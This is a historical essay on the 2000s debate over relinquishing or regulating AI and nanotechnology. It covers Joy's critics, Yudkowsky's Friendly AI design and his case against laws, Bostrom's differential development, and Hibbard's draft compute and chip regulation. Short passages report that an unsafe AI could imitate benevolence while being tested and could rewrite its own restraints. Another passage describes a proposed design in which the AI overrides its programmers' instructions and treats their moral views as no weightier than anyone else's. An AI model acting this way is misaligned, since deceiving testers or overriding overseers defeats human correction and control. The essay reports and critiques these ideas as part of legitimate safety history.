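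### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that miniaturization in every industry leads to nanotechnology and that many unconnected teams are working towards it, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. Giving up whole fields, he said, would be economic suicide, deny treatments to people with cancer, and drive the work underground, where terrorists would have the expertise to themselves.

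Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, as guidelines from Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed. They might also agree not to build replicators that carry their own instructions. Merkle had designed an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which each machine has to fetch the code for copying itself from a secure central server. If something went wrong, the operators could halt the copying by no longer sending the code. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators, defences tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, so his plan still involved the loss of privacy that made Joy's scheme unattractive.

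He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. Antivirus software had contained them, despite early fears that they would destroy computer networks, and he put the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit from the computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses don't kill people, but he thought this strengthened his case, since a lethal threat would provoke a much more vigorous response.

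Joy could have answered that even a vigorous defence against computer viruses relies on being able to recover from the first infections. Antivirus companies study a new virus after it has infected some machines, and the owners restore their files from backups, but the biosphere has no backup. He could also have said that terrorists would ignore a narrow ban as readily as a broad one, so the objection that a ban would drive work underground applies to Kurzweil's proposal too. Kurzweil's version does have the advantage that it restricts honest people much less, and so gives fewer of them a reason to break it.

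It's hard to tell how much the two men disagreed. Kurzweil thought Joy was demanding a halt to entire fields, but Joy wrote of "certain" technologies and never said where the boundary lay. Joy thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. A version of his plan that banned only the most dangerous replicators would have been much like Kurzweil's.

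Neither of them proposed much on AI. Kurzweil listed superhuman robots among the dangers Joy described and asked who could count on them to stay friendly, but both of his examples of fine-grained relinquishment concern nanotechnology. It is not obvious what a fine-grained rule for AI would be. A rule against self-copying would not be enough, because even a single superintelligent machine might be dangerous.

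### More's case that a ban is unworkable and wrong

Max More was a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, an organization that wanted people to use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits. His reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), was much angrier than Kurzweil's. He scolded Joy for ignoring earlier work on these dangers. (More was careless himself, and placed Moravec instead of Searle in the conversation with Kurzweil that had first alarmed Joy.)

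His practical objection was that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the worst people. More therefore wanted open societies to speed up development and put their effort into defences. Merkle raised the same worry in an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, saying that a ban must be 100 per cent effective to work at all, since one that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it.

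Whether Merkle is right depends on how much of the research remains to be done. Suppose 100,000 people are working on a technology and a ban stops 99.99 per cent of them, leaving ten. If the hard discoveries still lie ahead, ten people working in secret could need decades to make them. If the discoveries are already published, ten people may be enough. Joy therefore had reason to insist on acting early, before the ideas spread. But acting early means asking for a ban while the danger still looks like science fiction, when people are least likely to agree to one.

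More also thought relinquishment was "ethically appalling". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the believer gives up little and might gain an infinite reward. Relinquishment seems like a good bet only if it requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. More thought it had practically no chance of success and would do enormous harm, because billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time.

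The disagreement over relinquishment depends partly on how likely it was to work, as a rough calculation shows. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 per cent. If all of this risk came from Joy's three technologies, and relinquishment had a 1 per cent chance of removing it, relinquishment would save, on average, 0.3 per cent of six billion people, or 18 million lives. More than 50 million people were dying every year, so a ban that delayed cures for a third of them by one year would cancel the gain. If relinquishment had a 20 per cent chance of working, the gain would be 360 million lives, and the delay would have to last about twenty years to cancel it.

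These sums leave out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. The phrase "serial extinction" has the same flaw, since people who die of old age usually leave others behind. Anyone who counts future generations will side with Joy even if relinquishment has only a small chance of success, unless a partial ban makes disaster more likely, as More claimed but did not show. More might not have cared much about the arithmetic anyway, because he wrote that he found mere survival inadequate as a goal.

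More did agree that people had to keep working on the problem of runaway, unfriendly superintelligence, and he called for preventive measures against "rogue AIs" without describing any. He mainly suggested that people absorb the technology into their own bodies and organizations as fast as it arrived, so that it never became a separate rival. Kurzweil and Warwick were recommending much the same thing.

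### Brown and Duguid on what society does to technology

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, accused both Joy and his utopian opponents of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that futurists see a technology take one step, assume that the remaining steps are trivial, and count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Futurists, in their view, leave out the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who push the technology in other directions.

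Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, gave fuller evidence. In 1940 a physicist promised that uranium would soon heat homes and run cars. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests and boycotts in several countries forced companies to retreat. The firm that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it, then faced hundreds of millions of dollars in costs after the corn was found in places it should not have been.

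Brown and Duguid also questioned whether replicators could spread uncontrollably. They argued that anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and a virus that is too deadly destroys its own by killing its hosts. Human hosts can also organize against a virus, as they did with sanitation and rules for reporting disease. Artificial replicators would be weak at first and depend on carefully controlled conditions, so people would have a chance to contain them. Brown and Duguid did not think this guaranteed safety, and they wanted new institutions comparable to those Americans had created in response to industrialization and atomic energy.

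Joy could reasonably have replied that nuclear power and modified crops are visible, fairly slow, and easy for protesters to find. Accidents such as those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped stop nuclear power, but Joy's point was that humanity might not survive its first accident with a replicator. Society had also restrained power stations far better than warheads, which are more dangerous. Public opposition can delay golden rice but overlook a plague, so it is not a reliable guide to the worst risks.

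They were also unfair to Joy's remedy. They described it mainly as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, but Joy had asked for inspections and an international forum, the kind of institutions they recommended. They did agree with him that raising the alarm was valuable. They thought Malthus had helped to prevent mass starvation by predicting it, so they called such warnings "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and hoped that Joy's would be another. But they also blamed Malthus's arithmetic for cruel laws against the poor, and feared that exaggerated threats could lead to the loss of civil liberties.

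They thought Joy was wrong about robots. Machines could not learn in any significant way, they wrote, and computer science was almost as far as ever from building one with the common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a 2000 robotics conference at MIT where experts, asked to rate the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, collectively answered zero. This was a fair description of the robots of 2000, but Joy was writing about 2030, and the limits of machines in 2000 were weak evidence about what machines would be able to do thirty years later.

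Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, asked in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) whether researchers should stop computer science to prevent machines that might surpass humanity. His answer was "Absolutely not." He thought it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. He may be right, but then nobody can predict that superhuman machines will be harmless either.

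### What Joy did next

By October 2000 Joy was speaking publicly about the dangers roughly once a week. He also moved away from inspectors and treaties. In a later essay for *New Scientist*, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology*, he suggested replacing regulation with insurance. Companies would have to insure against the catastrophes they might cause, actuaries would set the price, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell.

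This is hard to reconcile with the *Wired* article, where Joy cited in a footnote an argument that strict liability could not replace regulation, because no developer could ever pay for destroying the biosphere. Insurance has the same problem. An insurer could not price human extinction from past claims, as it does factory fires, and no one would be left to pay or collect on the policy.

In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) wrote *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion article for the *New York Times*. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public online database. Kurzweil and Joy called this "extremely foolish". They argued that the genome was a weapon design, and that publishing it was worse than publishing the plans for an atomic bomb, because a bomb-maker still needs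 plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone with the genome could modify an ordinary flu virus. They also argued that the virus could kill tens of millions of people, while an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million.

Defenders of publication said the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy replied that researchers could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the complete sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. They called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological threats.

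Joy had written in 2000 that the new technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available, but he now wanted a crash programme to build defences. Kurzweil, who had opposed giving up broad fields of knowledge, now wanted to keep one piece of knowledge out of public hands. They did not mention AI, but their proposal was far more specific than anything in the *Wired* article, because it named the information to restrict and explained how legitimate researchers could still use it. They admitted that it came too late for the 1918 virus, whose genome was already online.

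## Why did some who feared AI oppose regulating it?

Kurzweil and More opposed Joy's plan partly because they expected the new technologies to do far more good than harm. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opposed it too, although its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought that a badly designed AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, was twenty when he set up the Institute in 2000 with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed that anything so intelligent would also be good. By 2001 he had decided that it would be good only if its builders designed it to be. He wanted careful people to work out the design and build the machine first, and he expected governments to get in their way.

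Yudkowsky had little authority to persuade others of this view. He told the journalist Declan McCullagh in an email that he had never attended high school or college, and that the Institute had no code because it was still begging for the money to write some. Leitl (2001) forwarded the email to a mailing list in *Fwd*.

### What Friendly AI required

In June 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out his design at book length. *Friendly AI* was his term for AI designed to keep its goals beneficial to people as it improves itself. He didn't think "Friendly" needed an exact definition before work could start, because practically everyone agrees that an AI that exterminates humanity has failed.

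Earlier writers had mostly assumed that people would have to hold a powerful machine back, with an off switch or something like Asimov's laws. Yudkowsky called this the "adversarial attitude". A machine that can rewrite its own program can also rewrite whatever restrains it, and if it is much more intelligent than its builders, it will find the gaps they missed. He put the alternative in a slogan: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The design therefore concentrated on what the machine would want:

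- Benefiting people is the AI's only ultimate goal. It values everything else, including its own survival and improvement, as a means to that end.
- The AI treats what its programmers tell it about this goal as evidence, which may be wrong.
- The AI has a model of how it came to exist, so that it can look for mistakes its programmers made while building it.
- A mature AI gives its programmers' moral opinions no more weight than anyone else's.

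A single ultimate goal should keep an AI stable while it rewrites itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained why with the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. An AI whose goal is to benefit people should likewise refuse a harmful change to its own code. But it can do so only if it can predict what the change would do, and it might have to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophic mistake.

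Treating instructions as evidence should protect against programmers' errors. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties both want fewer car accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer. Suppose the programmers favour the left and tell a traffic-control AI to keep cars there. A Friendly AI would treat this instruction as a guess about how to save lives, and would move the cars to the right if accident figures showed that side was safer. This example is easy because both parties have the same aim and accidents can be counted. People who disagree about animal experiments often disagree about the aim itself, and it is much less clear what an AI should count as evidence in that case.

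Yudkowsky also predicted that making an AI Friendly would take little extra work. Even for a reckless project, he expected it to need at most a tenth of the programmer-hours spent on the rest of the AI. The estimate matters because a careful team that has to do 10 per cent more work than a careless one can still win the race by being slightly better, but it will probably lose if it has to do twice as much. Nobody had built even a partial Friendly AI, so he had nothing to check the estimate against.

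### Guidelines on the nanotechnology model

The Institute also issued a short set of recommendations, the Guidelines on Friendly AI, which it modeled on the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines. The two institutes had close ties. Yudkowsky announced the draft of his design on Foresight's website, in *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, and the site described him as a Senior Associate.

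The Foresight Institute had begun its guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, with Drexler and Merkle among the participants. Besides the rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild, the guidelines asked developers to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that any copying error would scramble them, and to keep records of what their machines copied. Developers could also give each device an expiry date, and insurers might offer discounts to companies that complied. The precedent was the US government's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. The group declined to endorse a treaty because it might handicap only the countries that obeyed it. Joy joined a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, the idea he later developed in *New Scientist*.

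The Guidelines on Friendly AI similarly listed design features for developers to adopt voluntarily. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that they relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for them, so a wealthy organization could interpret them to suit itself. The criticism was fair, since the document was supposed to guide engineers. The nanotechnology guidelines were also vague in places, but their rule about encryption was at least specific enough for an engineer to know what to build.

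The two institutes disagreed about whether the guidelines should lead to government enforcement. Foresight expected its guidelines to become specific enough for governments to enforce, perhaps by certifying laboratories and making random inspections. Yudkowsky did not want this for AI. He accepted that an inspector could easily check whether a device encrypts its instructions and, with more effort, could probably establish whether an AI had certain features. But an inspector could not tell whether the programmers had deceived themselves about their motives when they explained Friendliness to the AI, and Yudkowsky thought such self-deception could ruin the result.

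### Why he expected laws to fail

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* gave regulation and relinquishment a minus sign each, and gave a plus sign to "selective support", meaning that people should pick the technology they want and help it along. Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting laws to do harm:

1. Legislators would adopt the rules that sound safest. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute", in the spirit of Asimov's laws.
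2. Such rules would outlaw the features that he thought made AI safe. A legislator would see an AI's freedom to revise its goals as a loophole, whereas Yudkowsky saw it as the way to correct the programmers' errors.
3. Courts could not enforce even a good rule. Yudkowsky compared it to a law that programmers must write modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Someone who doesn't understand modularity will write code that looks modular and isn't.
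4. Once a theory of Friendliness had official backing, people would fight over it politically and would stop improving it.
5. The most advanced projects would have the best researchers, who were also the likeliest to handle Friendliness well.

The comparison with modular code is a strong argument against laws that prescribe how to design an AI, but a much weaker one against laws that require tests, licences or accident reports. Drug regulators often don't know exactly how a medicine works, but they can still demand a trial before anyone sells it. Yudkowsky could have answered that a trial is little use if the product can detect that it is being tested. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop. That would make a company's own tests unreliable, as well as those required by regulators.

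His faith in the best researchers is the weakest part of the argument. A brilliant researcher can still be careless about the consequences of their work, and researchers seldom make the final decisions. Hibbard objected that the corporations and governments that paid for powerful AIs would decide what those AIs valued.

Yudkowsky argued that a review board of distinguished scientists would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it might cause chaos in all the others. He preferred to trust the process that brings the most capable people to the front of the field. But he also believed that a single incompetent project could kill everyone, and if so, stopping it would be worth a good deal of chaos elsewhere.

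He did want projects to face pressure from other researchers, who would judge how well each project was doing. They could use lists of design features, test problems and measures of performance, as long as nobody turned these into formal requirements. He told McCullagh that there was a good chance the government would interfere anyway and "mess up the Singularity".

### Why he thought delay would raise the risk

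Yudkowsky considered relinquishment impossible. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide halt to computing should first get the world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

He also thought that trying and failing would leave people worse off than not trying:

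1. A ban would stop only the people who obeyed it, as More and Merkle also argued, and Yudkowsky thought these were the likeliest to care about safety.
2. Computers would keep getting faster in the meantime. This makes AI easier to build, because programmers can make up for a lack of understanding with brute force, but it does not make Friendliness any easier to achieve.
3. As time passed, less and less capable people would therefore be able to build an AI, down to "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create one by accident.
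4. People would remain exposed to other dangers, above all nanotechnology, without a Friendly AI to help them.

His point about computing power was new and is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban AI programs but leave hardware alone. But his conclusion also depends on people learning little about Friendliness during the delay. He expected to improve his own theory "with time and experience", which is a reason to want more time. He answered that a ban would cripple academic work on Friendliness along with everything else. A badly written ban might, but governments could forbid people to build advanced AI and still pay for research on how to make it safe.

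Yudkowsky suspected that people liked relinquishment for emotional reasons. Leitl had written that Joy was right and that researchers should wait "until we're ready". In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that people who cannot tolerate any existential risk make bad choices. He said they will prefer a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to a definite 20 per cent risk. The option they prefer has an average risk of just over 59 per cent, roughly three times as high.

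Yudkowsky offered these numbers as an example, and they are very unfavourable to relinquishment. If a failed ban raised the risk from 20 to 60 per cent, a ban would need about a two-in-three chance of success to be worth attempting. If failure raised the risk only to 25 per cent, a one-in-five chance would be enough. He gave reasons to think that a failed ban would increase the risk, but none to think that the risk would triple.

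A similar calculation shows when a successful delay is worthwhile. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction if it arrives now, or 30 per cent if everyone waits ten years and uses the time well. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would end all other dangers to human survival, so those dangers matter only during the wait.

| Choice | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving AI | Overall chance |
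|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Ten-year delay, other dangers at 2% a year | 82% | 70% | 57% |
| Ten-year delay, other dangers at 0.2% a year | 98% | 70% | 69% |

With these figures for AI, delay is worthwhile if the risk from everything else is below about 1.5 per cent a year. A risk of 2 per cent a year would leave humanity only a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century, so this argument for haste requires great pessimism about dangers other than AI. Someone who expected nanotechnology to arrive soon, and to be as deadly as Joy feared, might well have been that pessimistic in 2001.

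Yudkowsky would have rejected the assumption that waiting lowers the risk from AI to 30 per cent, since he thought waiting would raise it. If he was right, delay is a mistake however small the other dangers are. But even a small reduction in the risk from AI can justify delay. If other dangers are 0.2 per cent a year, for example, a ten-year delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by slightly more than one percentage point.

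### Bostrom and the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale University, reached a similar conclusion about AI but saw a much larger role for governments. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed the ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. The first four were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. In his example of bad programming, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

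Bostrom agreed with Merkle that a ban on self-copying machines would work only if nobody broke it, and he doubted that any profitable technology could be banned so completely. (A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer might work despite some violations.) He thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive, so he recommended *differential technological development*, his term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

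Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people could not avoid facing its dangers eventually. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could advise them on policy and help them build defences quickly, which would shorten the period when nanotechnology favoured the attacker. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about the order a year earlier. The main exception Bostrom allowed was that nanotechnology would help scientists copy a human brain into a computer, which some people might think a safer route to superintelligence than programming one.

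The argument is sound if the risk from superintelligence stays the same whenever it arrives. But if people would use the extra years to learn how to control it, delay has a benefit that Bostrom left out. In his example, superintelligence protects people from a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. More than twenty years later, no such machine exists, so superintelligence has not yet been needed for that protection.

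In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so it was crucial that its designers give it original motivations friendly to people. His best-known example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which converts the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. These aims conflict whenever care takes time, and he did not say how much speed to give up.

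He did not oppose controls in general. He described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, one that benefits every country whether or not it pays, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. He wanted an international framework to share the burden. But he doubted that a treaty could bring in every country, even with payments to the reluctant ones, because some would hold out for a better deal.

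Bostrom therefore wanted powerful countries to be ready to act alone as a last resort. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, other laboratories are close behind, and plans for deadly replicators are already on the internet. He thought a coalition of countries should then limit the uses of assemblers, monitor everyone, and put pressure on any country that refused to join. If persuasion failed, the coalition should use force, and perhaps compensate the people of the country it attacked. He argued that developing such a technology without adequate regulation would itself be an act of aggression, because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing a few nuclear missiles in random directions.

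Oddly, he did not apply this reasoning to AI, though by his own account a country that built a superintelligence carelessly could also kill everyone on Earth. He may have held back because he wanted superintelligence early, to protect against everything else on his list.

### One actor, a majority or everyone

In 2008 Yudkowsky explained more clearly why he preferred building to regulating. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", part of a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

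- A *local* strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. Building a Friendly AI would be an example.
- A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of some larger body to agree, such as a legislature or the United Nations.
- A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, because a single defector can ruin it. Yudkowsky put the complete abandonment of a technology here.

Yudkowsky thought that strategies requiring everyone's cooperation never work, and that those requiring a majority's sometimes do, if their supporters have decades to build a movement. A small group can usually speed up a good technology, whereas slowing down a bad one usually takes a majority. He had made part of this point in 2001, when he wrote that selective support produces some benefit from the start. A campaign for a law, by contrast, may achieve nothing until it wins.

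This is a useful way to sort proposals, but a proposal's category depends on the technology. A halt requires everyone's cooperation if one programmer with an ordinary computer can build a superintelligence. But if the work needs enormous computers with chips that only a few companies can make, the countries where those companies operate could stop it without help from the rest.

Local strategies also have a weakness that he underrated. A careless group can adopt one as easily as a careful group can, and if several groups each decide that they are the ones to trust, they will race one another. In 2001 he had conceded that if computing power became superabundant, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred. The belief that responsible people should build advanced AI first later attracted the founders of several AI companies, who had different ideas about who was responsible.

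The Institute also had an interest in the matter, because it hoped to build the first superintelligence and would naturally prefer donations to regulation. Yudkowsky wrote that the most effective thing other people could do was to support Friendly AI, either independently or by supporting the Singularity Institute. This interest doesn't refute his case against regulation.

By 2010 the Institute's position had softened slightly. Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI promised such large benefits and competitive advantages. But they worried that the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win an arms race. They listed methods of international cooperation among the subjects that most needed research.

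### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky later supported much stricter controls than those he had once dismissed. In an article for *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and the tracking of advanced chips. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of what had been the Singularity Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued for an international treaty to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

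Several of his assumptions from 2001 had failed by then. He had expected Friendliness to be a small addition to the work, but now believed that nobody was close to knowing how to achieve it, while AI itself was advancing quickly. The leading projects had attracted very able researchers, as he had predicted, but he did not think those researchers could make their machines safe.

Engineers had also come to build AI in a way he had warned about. In 2001 he expected Friendliness to be harder to achieve if programmers used huge amounts of computing power to breed programs by directed evolution instead of designing them. The makers of the large neural networks of the 2020s train them rather than evolve them, but they also don't design the details and cannot simply read the networks' goals from the code. Training the most advanced networks also takes many thousands of specialized chips in buildings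 that inspectors can find, which makes a ban easier to verify than if the builder were a hacker in a basement.

Even with a treaty, governments would have to deal with countries that refused to sign it. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed using force against such countries, as Bostrom had proposed for nanotechnology in 2002.

His reasoning changed less than his conclusion. In his 2001 email, relinquishment looked foolish because the alternative carried only a 20 per cent risk. If the alternative carries a 95 per cent risk, and a failed ban does not change that risk, then a ban is the better choice even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of success.

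## What did a concrete plan to regulate AI look like in 2003?

In May 2003, when Yudkowsky still opposed all regulation of AI, he spent three weeks arguing about it by email with Bill Hibbard, mostly on SL4, a mailing list for people who took the singularity seriously. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote software that turned scientific data into three-dimensional pictures, and he had just published a book about superintelligence. Near the end, Yudkowsky challenged him to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

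Hibbard answered three days later with a draft. A later overview, *regulation and ai risk*, calls several authors who wanted to regulate AI research "vague on the details". That is fair to say of Joy, but Hibbard's draft has a numerical threshold, a plan for detecting cheats and a list of ways it might fail.

### Why Hibbard wanted a regulator

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about 100 years. He thought people would never agree to ban them, because wealth without work was too tempting. But he expected people to welcome rules that made the machines serve them better, as they had welcomed safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

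Hibbard was especially worried about inequality. He pointed out that the highest human IQ is only about twice the average, whereas the largest computer of the day might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. If people could buy intelligence the way they buy computers, the gap between the most intelligent and everyone else would become enormous. For this reason, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. His 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, has a chapter entitled "Public Education and Control", which he called the book's central point in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

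The argument with Yudkowsky began on 9 May, when Hibbard posted his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines. He accepted that the important ideas would come from individual researchers, many of them well-meaning. But researchers publish or sell their ideas, and governments sometimes seize them, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, so their owners would be corporations seeking profits and governments seeking military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, with an agency to monitor AI development, could make such owners protect everyone else.

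Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard had the wrong danger in mind, because few people want to destroy the world but someone might do it by accident. A general who thinks AIs do what they are told will suppose that the important question is who gives the orders. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody that naive could build an AI that obeyed him, so people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He added that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could easily give it values that represented the whole species.

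That last step doesn't follow, because a company might know how to make an AI serve humanity and still prefer one that served its shareholders. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered such a difficult skill would use it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard disagreed because he thought people in the past had used great skill for such ends.

The two dangers can also occur together, since a company rushing for profits is more likely to have an accident. Yudkowsky already feared that people would use brute force to build an AI, so a limit on computing power would have helped with both his problem and Hibbard's.

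### The draft regulation

Hibbard's proposed regulation is one sentence long. It requires any artifact that implements "learning" and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Hibbard expected a real regulation, with input from many experts, to be much longer. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

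Hibbard defined *learning* to mean that a system's responses to inputs change over time. By this definition, a library catalogue arguably learns, because it gives a different answer after someone adds a book. Companies that make chatbots, however, usually train a network and then stop changing it before they sell access to it. Hibbard's rule would cover the computers that trained the network, but might not cover the finished product.

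After consulting various experts, Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. He wanted a number high enough to leave ordinary applications alone, but low enough to exclude intelligence much greater than a human's. The rule would have started at ten brains' worth of computing power by Moravec's estimate, or a twentieth of a brain by Kurzweil's. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more than *N* could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how they used the programs. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

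In reinforcement learning, a machine tries various actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Hibbard's rule made *human happiness* the reward. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the program's score would initially be the larger machine's only reward. Hibbard wrote "initial" because he expected the machine to develop richer values from this one as it learned.

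Enforcement was the hard part, as he acknowledged, but he thought it had to last only until the singularity, when safe AIs would take over the job. He described a strict version and a looser one. The strict version worked like this:

- Only a government project could develop learning machines above N. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with private contractors, several competing designs and a budget large enough to lure talented designers away from illegal work.
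- The National Academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.
- Every chip above a certain power would contain a mechanism that detected when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem. The chip would then stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate.
- Governments could also ban open sales of these chips and allow only certified, inspected computer centres to have them.
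- Police would recruit informers. Building an AI takes a lot of people, and Hibbard expected some of them to take bribes or fall out and turn one another in.
- Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above N. New international bodies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would coordinate the inspections.

In the looser version, private companies could also build these machines if they had a licence. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that a design complied. In 2026, some AI companies promised to accept embedded evaluators much like these inspectors.

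The chip mechanism came from TCPA, a scheme the computer industry was then promoting. Critics expected the industry to use it to build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed TCPA, but he saw that very few companies owned chip factories, so a government that controlled the factories could control the chips.

The mechanism had a technical weakness because a chip can detect that it is exchanging data rapidly with thousands of others, but can't easily tell whether they are training an AI or forecasting the weather. Weather centres would therefore have needed certificates too, although the regulation exempted most of their programs because they didn't learn. This is inconvenient, but it might be a reasonable tradeoff for a rule that inspectors could enforce without reading anyone's code.

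### The chip limit and real chips

Hibbard set the chip limit at N divided by 1,000 or by 10,000, which is 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. Under either limit, anyone who wanted to reach N with unrestricted chips would need at least a thousand of them, and a thousand linked chips are harder to hide than one. He thought people needed powerful chips at home mainly for pictures and sound, and that 10<sup>12</sup> would be plenty. Experts also expected the existing chip technology to stop improving at roughly that speed, so he had reason to think the limit would affect consumers little.

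It would have cost them a great deal. The table compares both limits with the rated peak speed of single chips.

| Year | Chip | Operations a second | Multiple of the 10<sup>11</sup> limit | Multiple of the 10<sup>12</sup> limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Intel Pentium 4, in a fast desktop PC | about 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2006 | Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX, for video games | 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 3.5 | 0.35 |
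| 2008 | AMD Radeon HD 4850, for video games | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10 | 1 |
| 2018 | Apple A12, in the iPhone XS | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 50 | 5 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100, for data centres | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin, for data centres | up to 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 500,000 | 50,000 |

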